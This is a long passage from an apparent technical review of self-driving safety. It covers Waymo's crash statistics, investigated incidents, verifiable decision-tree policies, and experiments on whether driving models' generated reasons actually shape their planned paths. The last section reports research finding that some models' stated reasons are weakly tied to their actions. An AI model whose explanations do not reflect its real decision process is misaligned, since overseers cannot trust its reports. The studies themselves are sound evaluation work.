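Remote staff can advise a car when its software can't confidently interpret its surroundings. Crashes that follow such advice stay in Waymo's totals, so the comparison fairly reflects the risk to passengers and other road users. But it measures the cars and the staff together, which makes it weaker evidence about the learned controller. The crash rate could rise if Waymo employed fewer remote staff per car, even with no change to the software. The federal reports don't help separate the two. Teoh and colleagues point out that the reports don't even distinguish remote advice from remote driving.

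Empty cars explain only a small part of Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Someone was hurt or may have been in 6 of those 31, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, the total number of these crashes would have been about 38 percent higher. Applying the same increase to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would shrink the reduction from 82 percent to about 75 percent. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag comparison also shows an 82 percent reduction.

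The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars. Waymo replies that this is the traffic its cars replace. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. No such comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. They would need an injury rate 82 percent below the average to equal Waymo's, which seems unlikely. Still, beating the average is a modest standard for a machine that cannot get drunk. Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, say that a lower rate than humans' does not by itself make a car safe.

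The objection about new places is the hardest to answer. Early data from a new city can be inconclusive. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven about half a million driverless miles in Austin and had two police-reportable crashes there, a rate 3 percent above the human rate. After 21 million miles, its injury rate in Austin is 84 percent below the human rate. Atlanta, with fewer than 9 million miles, shows a similar reduction. These results are encouraging for similar cities, but none of the five areas has much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways.

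### Other operators

No other company's record allows this comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data, and federal law doesn't require them to. Without mileage, readers can't tell whether a company has few crashes because its fleet is safe or because its fleet is small.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports. This can show that a fleet has an unusual share of one kind of crash, but not whether it crashes often. For example, T-bone collisions made up 29 percent of police-reportable driverless crashes at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 17 percent at Waymo. Cruise may have been worse than Waymo at junctions, or it may have been better at avoiding other kinds of crashes.

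### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Investigations of single failures examine one event using a full set of logs. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the car's decisions from its recorded data and published its report in 2019.

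The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 19 metres per second, and hard braking would have stopped it in under 30 metres. But the software repeatedly reclassified her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, which it needed to predict where she was going. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

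The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency action, because false alarms had caused needless braking. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The board found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision contributed. Uber then removed the pause before braking, kept Volvo's system switched on, made the software retain an object's history when its label changed, and put a second person in each car. The car detected Herzberg in time, so a better camera would not have saved her. The errors were in the software's predictions and in the assumptions and responses its designers had programmed.

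### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The engineering consultancy Exponent, working for Cruise, found that the car moved a second time because its software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software was designed to leave the traffic lane after a minor side impact, a sensible response to a scrape that becomes dangerous when someone is under the car. One camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of her.

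California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash. Federal regulators later penalised Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. General Motors eventually closed the robotaxi business.

The worst part of this event came after the collision, so neither a collision-avoidance proof nor a run-time filter that only prevents collisions would have covered it. By then the car had already violated the specification "avoid hitting anyone" and needed another one, such as "do not move until you know where the person is."

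### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Austin's school district then counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. At least five happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software.

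Waymo filed a recall, which for a software fault means an update, not a garage visit. According to the technology trade group NetChoice, the recall covered more than 3,000 vehicles, and Waymo has since worked with the Austin district to collect data on bus light patterns. That work suggests that the cars had trouble recognising when a bus's signals were active. The violations after the first update suggest that Waymo had not found the whole cause. The federal review remains open.

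The rule was clear, since it is in every state's traffic law and every learner's handbook. People discovered the fault by seeing the cars break the law, not through crash statistics.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated entries into work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic.

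California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety." MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, under its permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. The ban stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It was the company's second freeway pause of the year.

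A car could enter a lane closure because it failed to detect the cones, or because it detected them but misidentified which lanes they closed. It could also identify the closure correctly and still plan a path through it, if the planner gave too much weight to making progress. These faults would look the same from the roadside but need different repairs.

| Case | What the car did | Cause | What changed | Where the fault lay |
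|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Hit a pedestrian it had detected 5.6 seconds earlier | Lost her track at each new label; no provision for crossing mid-road; one-second pause; inattentive safety driver | Pause removed, Volvo's braking kept on, second operator | Prediction and specification |
| Cruise, 2023 | Dragged a pedestrian after hitting her | Mistook the collision for a side impact | Recall of 950 cars; permits suspended | Perception and the response after the crash |
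| School buses, 2025–26 | Passed buses that had stopped for children | Software fault, probably in recognising active signals; federal review open | Recall of over 3,000 cars; data collection on bus lights | Probably perception |
| Freeway closures, 2026 | Entered closed work zones | Not settled | Freeway ban in California; pause elsewhere | Perception or planning |

### Why the crash rate missed the school buses

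Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo. Police records work the same way, so the rule is fair, but a car that illegally passes a school bus and hits nobody adds nothing to the total. If one illegal pass in a thousand injured a child, the 19 passes in Austin would be expected to cause 0.019 injuries, while Waymo's cars had about 11 injury crashes of all kinds in that city. No statistical test could detect the fault from those numbers, even though every car with the same software might share it. The comparison reveals even less about the freeway closures, because it excludes freeways.

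Developers can find such a fault much sooner by checking a written rule. They can check "Never pass a school bus while its red lights are flashing" every time a vehicle in the fleet encounters a school bus, and detect the first violation without waiting for an injury. The closures and the Cruise dragging would also have violated one-sentence rules. But someone has to think of each rule beforehand, and Cruise's designers apparently hadn't considered that a person could be under the car.

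NetChoice argues that what matters is whether the cars are safer than human drivers, and notes that no software update follows when a person speeds through a school zone. This comparison matters because four investigated cases can't show how often a fleet fails, or whether people fail in the same way more often per mile. If a city banned Waymo over the school bus incidents and average human drivers took over its trips, more pedestrians would probably be injured.

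But the comparison with human drivers doesn't make the fault acceptable, because Waymo can keep the low crash rate and also stop for the buses. A run-time filter could enforce the rule only if the car reliably detected the flashing red lights, and detecting them seems to have been the difficult part in Austin.

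## Policies simple enough to read and to verify

If a learned controller is a short list of conditions, a person can read all of it and a solver can check it against a specification. This is the most direct link between interpretability and safety guarantees, but it holds only if the car runs that same controller.

### The case against explaining a policy afterwards

Varshney and Alemzadeh treat interpretable models as a form of inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard instead of controlling it. Leaving hydrogen out of an airship removes the danger of fire, while equipment that prevents sparks only controls it. In a learned model, the hazard may be a pattern that held in the training data by accident, as in the earlier example of a car that brakes at a junction because of a billboard. If the policy is a short list of conditions, an engineer can find the condition that refers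 to the billboard and delete it.

A post hoc explanation doesn't give the engineer this option, they argue, because "the interpretation is not the decision rule that is actually used". Suppose an explanation describes a network as braking whenever the gap is below 30 metres. If the network always does this, the engineers could install the rule and discard the network. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong in some situations and doesn't show which. Those situations are likely to be unusual, because people usually fit and check explanations on ordinary driving.

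This is a good argument against using an explanation as a guarantee, but even an imperfect explanation can help an engineer find a real fault. The argument also shows only that people can inspect the rule that actually controls the system if it is readable. The rule could still be unsafe.

### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "is the gap below 30 metres?" Each question and each final action is a node. Trees are easy to read but hard to train by trial and error. On cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, an earlier tree-based method reached only about half the maximum score.

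In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore train a neural network first, then use their algorithm, VIPER, to copy it into a decision tree.

1. Train a network with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Run the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that. Record the states it visits and the action the network would take in each.
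3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Give each state a weight that reflects how costly a wrong action would be there, and draw a new training set in proportion to the weights.
5. Fit a decision tree to this set with a standard algorithm.
6. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the tree that performs best.

Step 2 addresses the weakness of imitation in a closed loop by supplying the right action even for states that the tree reaches only after making a mistake.

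The weight in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards. V(s) is the same quantity for the network's own choice, and the minimum covers all available actions. Suppose that on an open road the values are 50 for accelerating, 49 for holding speed and 47 for braking. The weight is then 50 − 47 = 3. Just behind a slower car, they might be 40 for braking, −200 for holding speed and −260 for accelerating, which gives a weight of 300. The second state is 100 times as likely to enter the training set, so the tree spends its few questions where mistakes matter.

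The weights make the trees much smaller. In Bastani and colleagues' experiments on the video game Pong, a tree trained with the weights needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a tree trained with every mistake counted equally needed 7,967.

### An error at the edge of the screen

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that this tree always wins, because they had no equations for the game. They built a simpler version in which a ball bounces off the walls and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. Five numbers describe the state, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. For this version, VIPER produced a tree that played perfectly with 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 final actions).

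To cover games of any length, Bastani and colleagues used a property that repeats. If a ball that starts in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, the player never loses. Because the ball moves in straight lines and the tree only compares numbers with thresholds, this property can be written as a set of linear inequalities. They used Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, to search for a game in which the ball doesn't return in time.

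Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this failure by hand and found a region of states in which the decision tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree to select a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units, on a screen 30 units wide, also fixed the problem. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

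The original network did not make this mistake, so the copying had introduced it. But Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network made others.

They also compared how long it takes to check trees and networks. For five states in the full game of Pong, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network with the same inputs, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran for an hour on the fifth without finishing. The difference has probably narrowed, because verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex came out in 2017.

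### Cart-pole trees over longer periods

On the cart-pole task, a decision tree with a single test achieved a perfect score. The Z3 solver proved that the pole stays up, but only under a linear approximation of the physics and only for the first ten steps, which last a fifth of a second in the usual version of the task.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and checked them over more time steps. They selected three with nearly perfect scores and added three from a newer method that trains trees without copying a network. All six passed the check for ten steps, but none passed for 200. Four of these failures may come only from over-approximation. For the other two trees, both trained with VIPER, König and colleagues found real starting positions from which the policy fails. One of these trees failed from 12 of 100 million random starts, so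 a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of catching a failure.

The other has a depth of three, so it contains at most seven questions. Anyone could read it in a minute, but predicting what happens after a hundred steps of interaction with the pole requires calculating the closed loop.

König and colleagues then used the failed proofs to improve the policies. They traced each possible violation back to earlier states and started half of the new training runs from there. They tested this on a second task, in which a car must swing back and forth to get out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, they obtained a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. The same procedure without the targeted starts succeeded in 46.

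Cart-pole was harder. The average proven period rose from 64 steps to at least 93, but no tree reached 200. Most attempts ended because the verifier ran out of memory, even though the state in this task has only four numbers. The average score also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

Theory suggests such difficulties are unavoidable in general. A single decision of a tree is easy to check, because a program can go through the final actions one at a time. But Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a system controlled by a tree is safe for unlimited time, even when the physics is extremely simple. For a limited period the problem is solvable, but it is at least as hard as checking one decision of a neural network, which is NP-complete. A readable controller therefore removes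 only part of the difficulty, because the rest comes from the repeated interaction between the controller and the physical system.

### Readable programs and trees for driving

A readable policy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive in a racing simulator, then searched for a program that chose similar actions. They specified the program's general form as a set of standard control formulas with conditions for switching between them, and used the search to fill in the numbers. As in VIPER, they kept adding situations the program encountered to those used to compare it with the network.

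The resulting program for acceleration fits in a few lines. Let r be the engine speed, on the simulator's scale. The target r* is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The acceleration command is

3.97 (r* − r) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of r* − r) + 48.79 (r_previous − r).

The first term pushes the engine speed towards the target, the second corrects persistent errors, and the third reduces the command when the engine speed is rising quickly. At a steady engine speed of 0.42, the command is about 0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 elsewhere.

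The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors, and neither measures the distance to anything ahead. A reader can therefore see that the car would accelerate towards a stopped vehicle exactly as it would on an empty track. Neither fast lap times nor a proof that the car stays on the track would reveal this.

Verma and colleagues report that their programs completed laps but performed worse than the network. However, the programs drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred better to tracks not used in training. A short formula is less able to overfit to a single track.

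In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) applied tree extraction to self-driving cars. They first trained a network by reinforcement learning with safety distances built in, then extracted a decision tree using a method that also favours safe behaviour. They report that the tree was safer than the network, so extracting a tree doesn't always reduce safety. They also proved that the policy avoids all catastrophic events when linear equations describe the car's motion.

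Linear equations approximate gentle driving well. For example, a car's sideways movement depends on the sine of its angle to the lane. A linear model replaces the sine with the angle itself, with an error of about 0.1 percent at 5 degrees and 5 percent at 30 degrees. A proof for the linear model is therefore least reliable in a sharp swerve, unless it includes a margin for such errors.

### When a proof about the tree covers the network

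A proof about the tree does not cover the network, so a company that verified the tree and then deployed the network because it drives better would have no proof for its car. Even if the two agreed on 99.9 percent of decisions, a car that makes ten decisions a second would depart from the verified behaviour every 100 seconds on average. A fault found in the tree may also be absent from the network, as it was in the simplified Pong game.

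The proof for the tree extends to the network if engineers can bound how far the network's commands differ from the tree's. Suppose they prove that the tree keeps the car safe even when every acceleration command is off by up to 0.5 metres per second squared. If the network's command is always within that margin of the tree's, the network is safe too. The bound has to hold in every state the car could enter, so an average difference of 0.5 is not enough.

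Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, study this worst-case difference under the name maximum deviation. Varshney is one of the researchers. They compare a model f with a reference model f₀ that people already consider safe, and calculate

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over every x in C,

where D measures the difference between two outputs. C, the certification set, should contain every input the model could conceivably receive, however unlikely.

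The calculation is exact and quick for two decision trees. Suppose a trusted tree brakes at 3 m/s² when the gap is below 40 metres and otherwise holds the car's speed. A new tree brakes at 3 m/s² when the gap is below 30 metres, holds the speed from 30 to 60 metres, and accelerates at 1 m/s² above 60 metres.

| Gap (m) | Trusted rule (m/s²) | New tree (m/s²) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
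| 30 to 40 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 40 to 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four comparisons cover every possible gap. The maximum deviation is 3, and the table shows where it occurs. In general, the number of comparisons is at most the number of final actions in one tree times the number in the other.

Additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input, are also easy to verify. A program can find the largest and smallest contribution of each input on its own. With ten inputs and 100 possible values each, that takes 1,000 evaluations, whereas checking every combination would take 10²⁰.

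When a model is a black box, a program can only try inputs and estimate the model's maximum difference from another model, so the bounds are looser. Wei and colleagues find that this remains true if only one of the two models is a black box. In their analysis, a readable tree therefore does not make it easier to bound the tree's difference from an opaque network. A neural network verifier could find tighter bounds by examining the inside of the network and comparing it with each of the tree's actions in turn, but the tree was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

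A large deviation isn't necessarily dangerous. In a mortgage-application example, Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the new model where it differs most from the old one. In another example, they found a dip in a model of personal income, possibly an artefact of the data. People can use the measure to decide where to look. It was designed for single predictions, so for a driving policy, someone would still have to work out how a deviation affects a whole drive.

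### Explaining the shield and leaving the policy opaque

Another option is to keep the neural network and make only the safety component readable. A shield is normally a huge table of states and permitted actions. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn this table into a hierarchy of decision trees.

The first tree sorts states by risk. In a safe state every action is acceptable, in a critical state only some are, in a dangerous state none are, and in an unsafe state the violation has already happened. A second tree shows which actions the shield permits in the current branch of the first. In one example, a car 4 metres from an obstacle is in a critical state because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and it must brake because the distance is below 5. If the user wants to know why the car may not hold its speed, the program shows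 that after one step the car would be 2 metres from the obstacle, where even braking could not prevent a collision.

Rieder and colleagues measured the sizes of these trees for a simulated highway, where the shield keeps a distance of 20 metres, and for an aircraft that must stay near the centre line while taxiing. The sizes for the second tree are averages.

| Task | Entries in table | Nodes in a single tree | First tree | Second tree |
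|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The hierarchy helps most in the largest task, where it reduces the number of nodes from 555 to about 100. In the simpler tasks, a single tree is already small.

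This approach avoids the main objection to post hoc explanations, because the first tree classifies every state in the model exactly as the shield does. But it explains only why an action is forbidden. If the shield permits both overtaking and staying behind, the trees don't explain why the network chose one over the other.

The trees are also small because people supply useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. A tree given only the two vehicles' positions would need a long series of questions to express "less than 5 metres apart". Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

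### Checking a readable summary of the policy

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a policy as a graph that a person can read and that Storm, a model checker, can analyse for paths to unsafe states. A program builds the graph by grouping the states from recorded runs, giving each group a short description such as "near the start", and drawing arrows for the observed transitions. A second program then searches for failures by running the policy from states with a high estimated risk and pushing it towards unfamiliar states.

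The graph often differed from the policy, matching its action in 83 percent of groups in a navigation task, 51 percent in a maze and 37 percent in a simulation of insulin dosing. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search found 86 in the navigation task and 94 in the maze. The search counts a violation whenever a learned risk estimate is high enough, so some of these may be false alarms.

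Le and colleagues then added a run-time filter and repeated the test on the navigation task and the maze. Storm no longer found any violations in the graph, but the search still found 57 in the navigation task and 63 in the maze. Anyone relying on the readable graph alone would have concluded that the policy was safe. Le and colleagues therefore reject a policy if its graph contains a violation, but don't accept one just because its graph contains none. They also prove an upper bound on the probability that the graph and the search both miss a violation. The bound assumes that every unsafe path either appears in the graph or starts in a group marked as high-risk, which recorded runs can't guarantee.

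### Performance, size and cameras

The evidence is mixed on the common objection that readable policies perform worse. VIPER's trees matched the network in Pong and cart-pole, and scored about 4 percent lower on a simulated running robot. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* describes trees trained directly with gradient methods. These matched or beat the comparison policies, by up to 33 percent in driving scenarios, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. Readable policies seem to lose little or no performance on tasks that a few numbers describe well.

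Size is a more serious problem. The tree for the running robot has 9,757 nodes, so a person could follow any single decision through it but could not review the whole policy for mistakes. Even the Pong tree, with 769 nodes, contains 384 questions. Policies therefore become too large for a person to review well before they become too large for a program to check one decision at a time.

Camera images are the hardest input for readable policies. A decision tree that works directly on an image would test whether one pixel out of thousands is brighter than some threshold, which means nothing to a reader. Bastani and colleagues avoided this by giving their Pong tree seven numbers extracted from the image, and the method of Le and colleagues does not accept images. A car could combine a neural perception system with a readable planner, but then the proof and the reader would both depend on the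 perception system's list of objects.

### Verifiable without being readable

Some controllers can be verified even though nobody can read them, such as small neural networks and the Boolean circuits that Kresse and colleagues repaired. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) modeled a car on a highway and proved conditions under which it avoids collisions on trips of any length. They then used the model to check a neural network controller and found numerous counterexamples, without having to understand the network.

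*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a similar method for cruise control. The method analyses the physics once and reuses the result for each new network. The checks took between 47 and 300 seconds. One network caused crashes. After it was retrained, the method certified it as safe except in a remaining region of states, where an emergency-braking controller can take over.

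For these small controllers, then, readability isn't necessary for a proof. It mainly helps people find what the specification left out, such as the racing program's lack of any response to obstacles, and repair faults. Bastani and colleagues fixed their Pong player by adding one question, and they could see exactly which decisions it changed. Retraining the cruise-control network changed weights throughout the network and still left some states uncovered.

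## Experiments on explaining neural driving policies

Networks that drive from camera images are far too large to read, and a decision tree trained to imitate one is a different controller. To learn why such a network brakes, engineers have to rely on indirect explanations, such as a heat map over the camera image, a sentence that the network generates along with its planned path, or a measurement of its internal numbers. Any of these may be unfaithful, but when an explanation names a cause, researchers can test it by changing that cause and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

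### Heat maps in two video games

One way to make a heat map, also called a saliency map, is to blur a small patch of the image, record how much the network's output changes, and repeat for every patch. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used such maps to explain game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty used the map to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further evidence.

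Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The heat map often lights up where a tunnel has opened through the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the heat map should light up at a tunnel wherever it is. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the heat map became brighter at the tunnel on one side of the screen and dimmer on the other.

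In heat maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game with enemies to avoid, an enemy's brightness had little or no relation to its distance from the agent over 1,000 frames. Moving an enemy closer barely changed its brightness. Nearby enemies had seemed brighter at first, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. A heat map that highlights pedestrians is similarly poor evidence that a car treats a nearby pedestrian as more urgent than a distant one.

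The Amidar maps also highlighted the score on the screen, often as strongly as the agent's own character. When Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number, the agent earned less reward, usually because it died sooner. The heat maps had therefore revealed a real weakness, but they did not show how serious it was, because they looked much the same whether a change to the score did a little harm or a lot. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to suggest explanations and then testing those explanations with experiments.

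### When more information makes driving worse

The Amidar agent depended on a signal that accompanied good play in training but shouldn't have affected its decisions. Driving policies that imitate people can make the same mistake, called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to predict braking from the light. When that network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it doesn't start braking. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to rely on what it sees on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead.

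A record of the car's own recent actions can mislead a network in the same way. Suppose a log contains ten decisions a second and the driver brakes once a minute. Of the 600 decisions in a minute, only two switch between braking and not braking. A policy that always repeats the previous decision matches the driver on the other 598, or 99.7 percent of the total, but never starts to brake on its own. Researchers call this the copycat problem.

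De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, in which researchers trained two driving networks with the same architecture but gave one the car's past path as an extra input. The network with the extra input predicted unseen human driving better, with an error measure of 0.83 compared with 0.99. But when the networks drove, it covered only about half the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in simpler tasks. In Pong, they drew the agent's previous action on the screen as a small number, and the resulting policy had a lower prediction error but played worse.

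To fix this, they find out which inputs the policy should use. They train a single network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset. They then run it with different subsets and look for the one that gets the most reward. Alternatively, they ask an expert what to do in the states where the network's actions differ most between subsets. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, so the algorithm estimates the value of most of them from a limited number of trials.

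*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified environments, to which they had added the misleading input themselves. Among other fixes that researchers have tried, *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) says causal confusion is still unsolved, because each form has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) is more optimistic about the copycat problem and presents an open training recipe meant to deal with it. The resulting camera-only policy did better in simulation than two much larger Nvidia models.

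The main safety lesson is that accuracy on recorded driving can't reveal this fault, and may even improve because of it. Closed-loop driving shows that something is wrong, and an explanation that identified the dashboard light would also show the engineers what to remove.

### Driving models that generate reasons

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and generate both text and a planned path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a prominent example. The model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then generates a short reason for the car's next action, such as that it should slow down because the light ahead is red. A decoder then turns the model's output, including this reason, into a path covering about the next six seconds.

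Nvidia reports that the model planned up to 12 percent more accurately on difficult cases than a version that generated only paths. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. Generating reasons therefore seems to go with better driving, but these gains don't show that the text explains the path. Training on reasons could improve the network's internal processing of the scene even if the decoder largely ignored the text.

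In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models by editing the text and keeping the images the same. They deleted the text, changed the decision in it (from "nudge left" to "nudge right", for instance), or inserted a decision from another scene. They also reworded the text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of this rewording from the effects of the other edits. For comparison, they blanked out the cameras. The table shows how far the planned path moved on average, in metres. The figures for ORION come from a different set of scenes.

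| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

In ORION and AutoVLA, deleting the text affects the path more than changing the decision stated in it, so the text is a poor explanation of the path. In Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning of the text does affect the path. Deleting the text had no more effect than rewording it, which suggests that the images and recent motion are usually enough to produce the same path, but a wrong decision in the text can change it.

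Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the largest effect of changing the text's meaning was a fifth of the effect of blanking the same model's cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since blanking the cameras leaves the car unable to see. Changing the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2 metres on average, which could matter a great deal beside a cyclist.

### Agreement between the text and the path

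A simpler check is whether the car's path matches the text. When Alpamayo 1.5's text specified left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, even though editing the decision had little effect on the path. AutoVLA's text and path probably match because both follow from the same images. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the text caused the path.

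The poor result for Alpamayo 1.5 may partly reflect how Manalu and colleagues measured direction. They judged it by the side on which the path ended, but a car that moves slightly right on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) warn about this problem in *Drive the Thoughts*. They had people compare 100 of the model's paths, covering all kinds of manoeuvre, with its text. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 cases, which is much better than chance, but not in the other 26.

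Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that the text gave as the reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. When they ran the model again, the new text didn't mention the object in any of the cases they examined. But the path didn't always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left, while the path stayed about the same.

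Good driving is not a sign of good reasons either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which objects were affecting the car, which could soon affect it and which were irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The models' scores had no statistically detectable relation to the accuracy of their paths, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. In a related study described by Yu and colleagues, Foutter and colleagues had people evaluate Alpamayo models and found that further reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

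### False reasons in closed-loop driving

All these tests examined single plans. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the text while the models drove in the CARLA simulator, so each altered plan affected what the car met next. As a control, they fed each model's own text back in through the same procedure, which left the single plans identical.

ORION's text agreed with its driving in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the scenario and distance, but this agreement did not depend on the text's meaning. One text that made the car brake shortened its planned path by 0.44 metres on average, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts", which is common in ORION's scene descriptions, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

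Alpamayo 1.5 behaved very differently. On an empty road, a false sentence about a pedestrian shortened the next two seconds of the plan by only 0.35 metres. But when the sentence was in place at every step, the car was 15 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. A false sentence about another car put it 20 metres behind. Each new plan started from a slower car, so the small changes added up. Manalu and colleagues' measurements of single plans may therefore understate the effect of a persistent error in the text.

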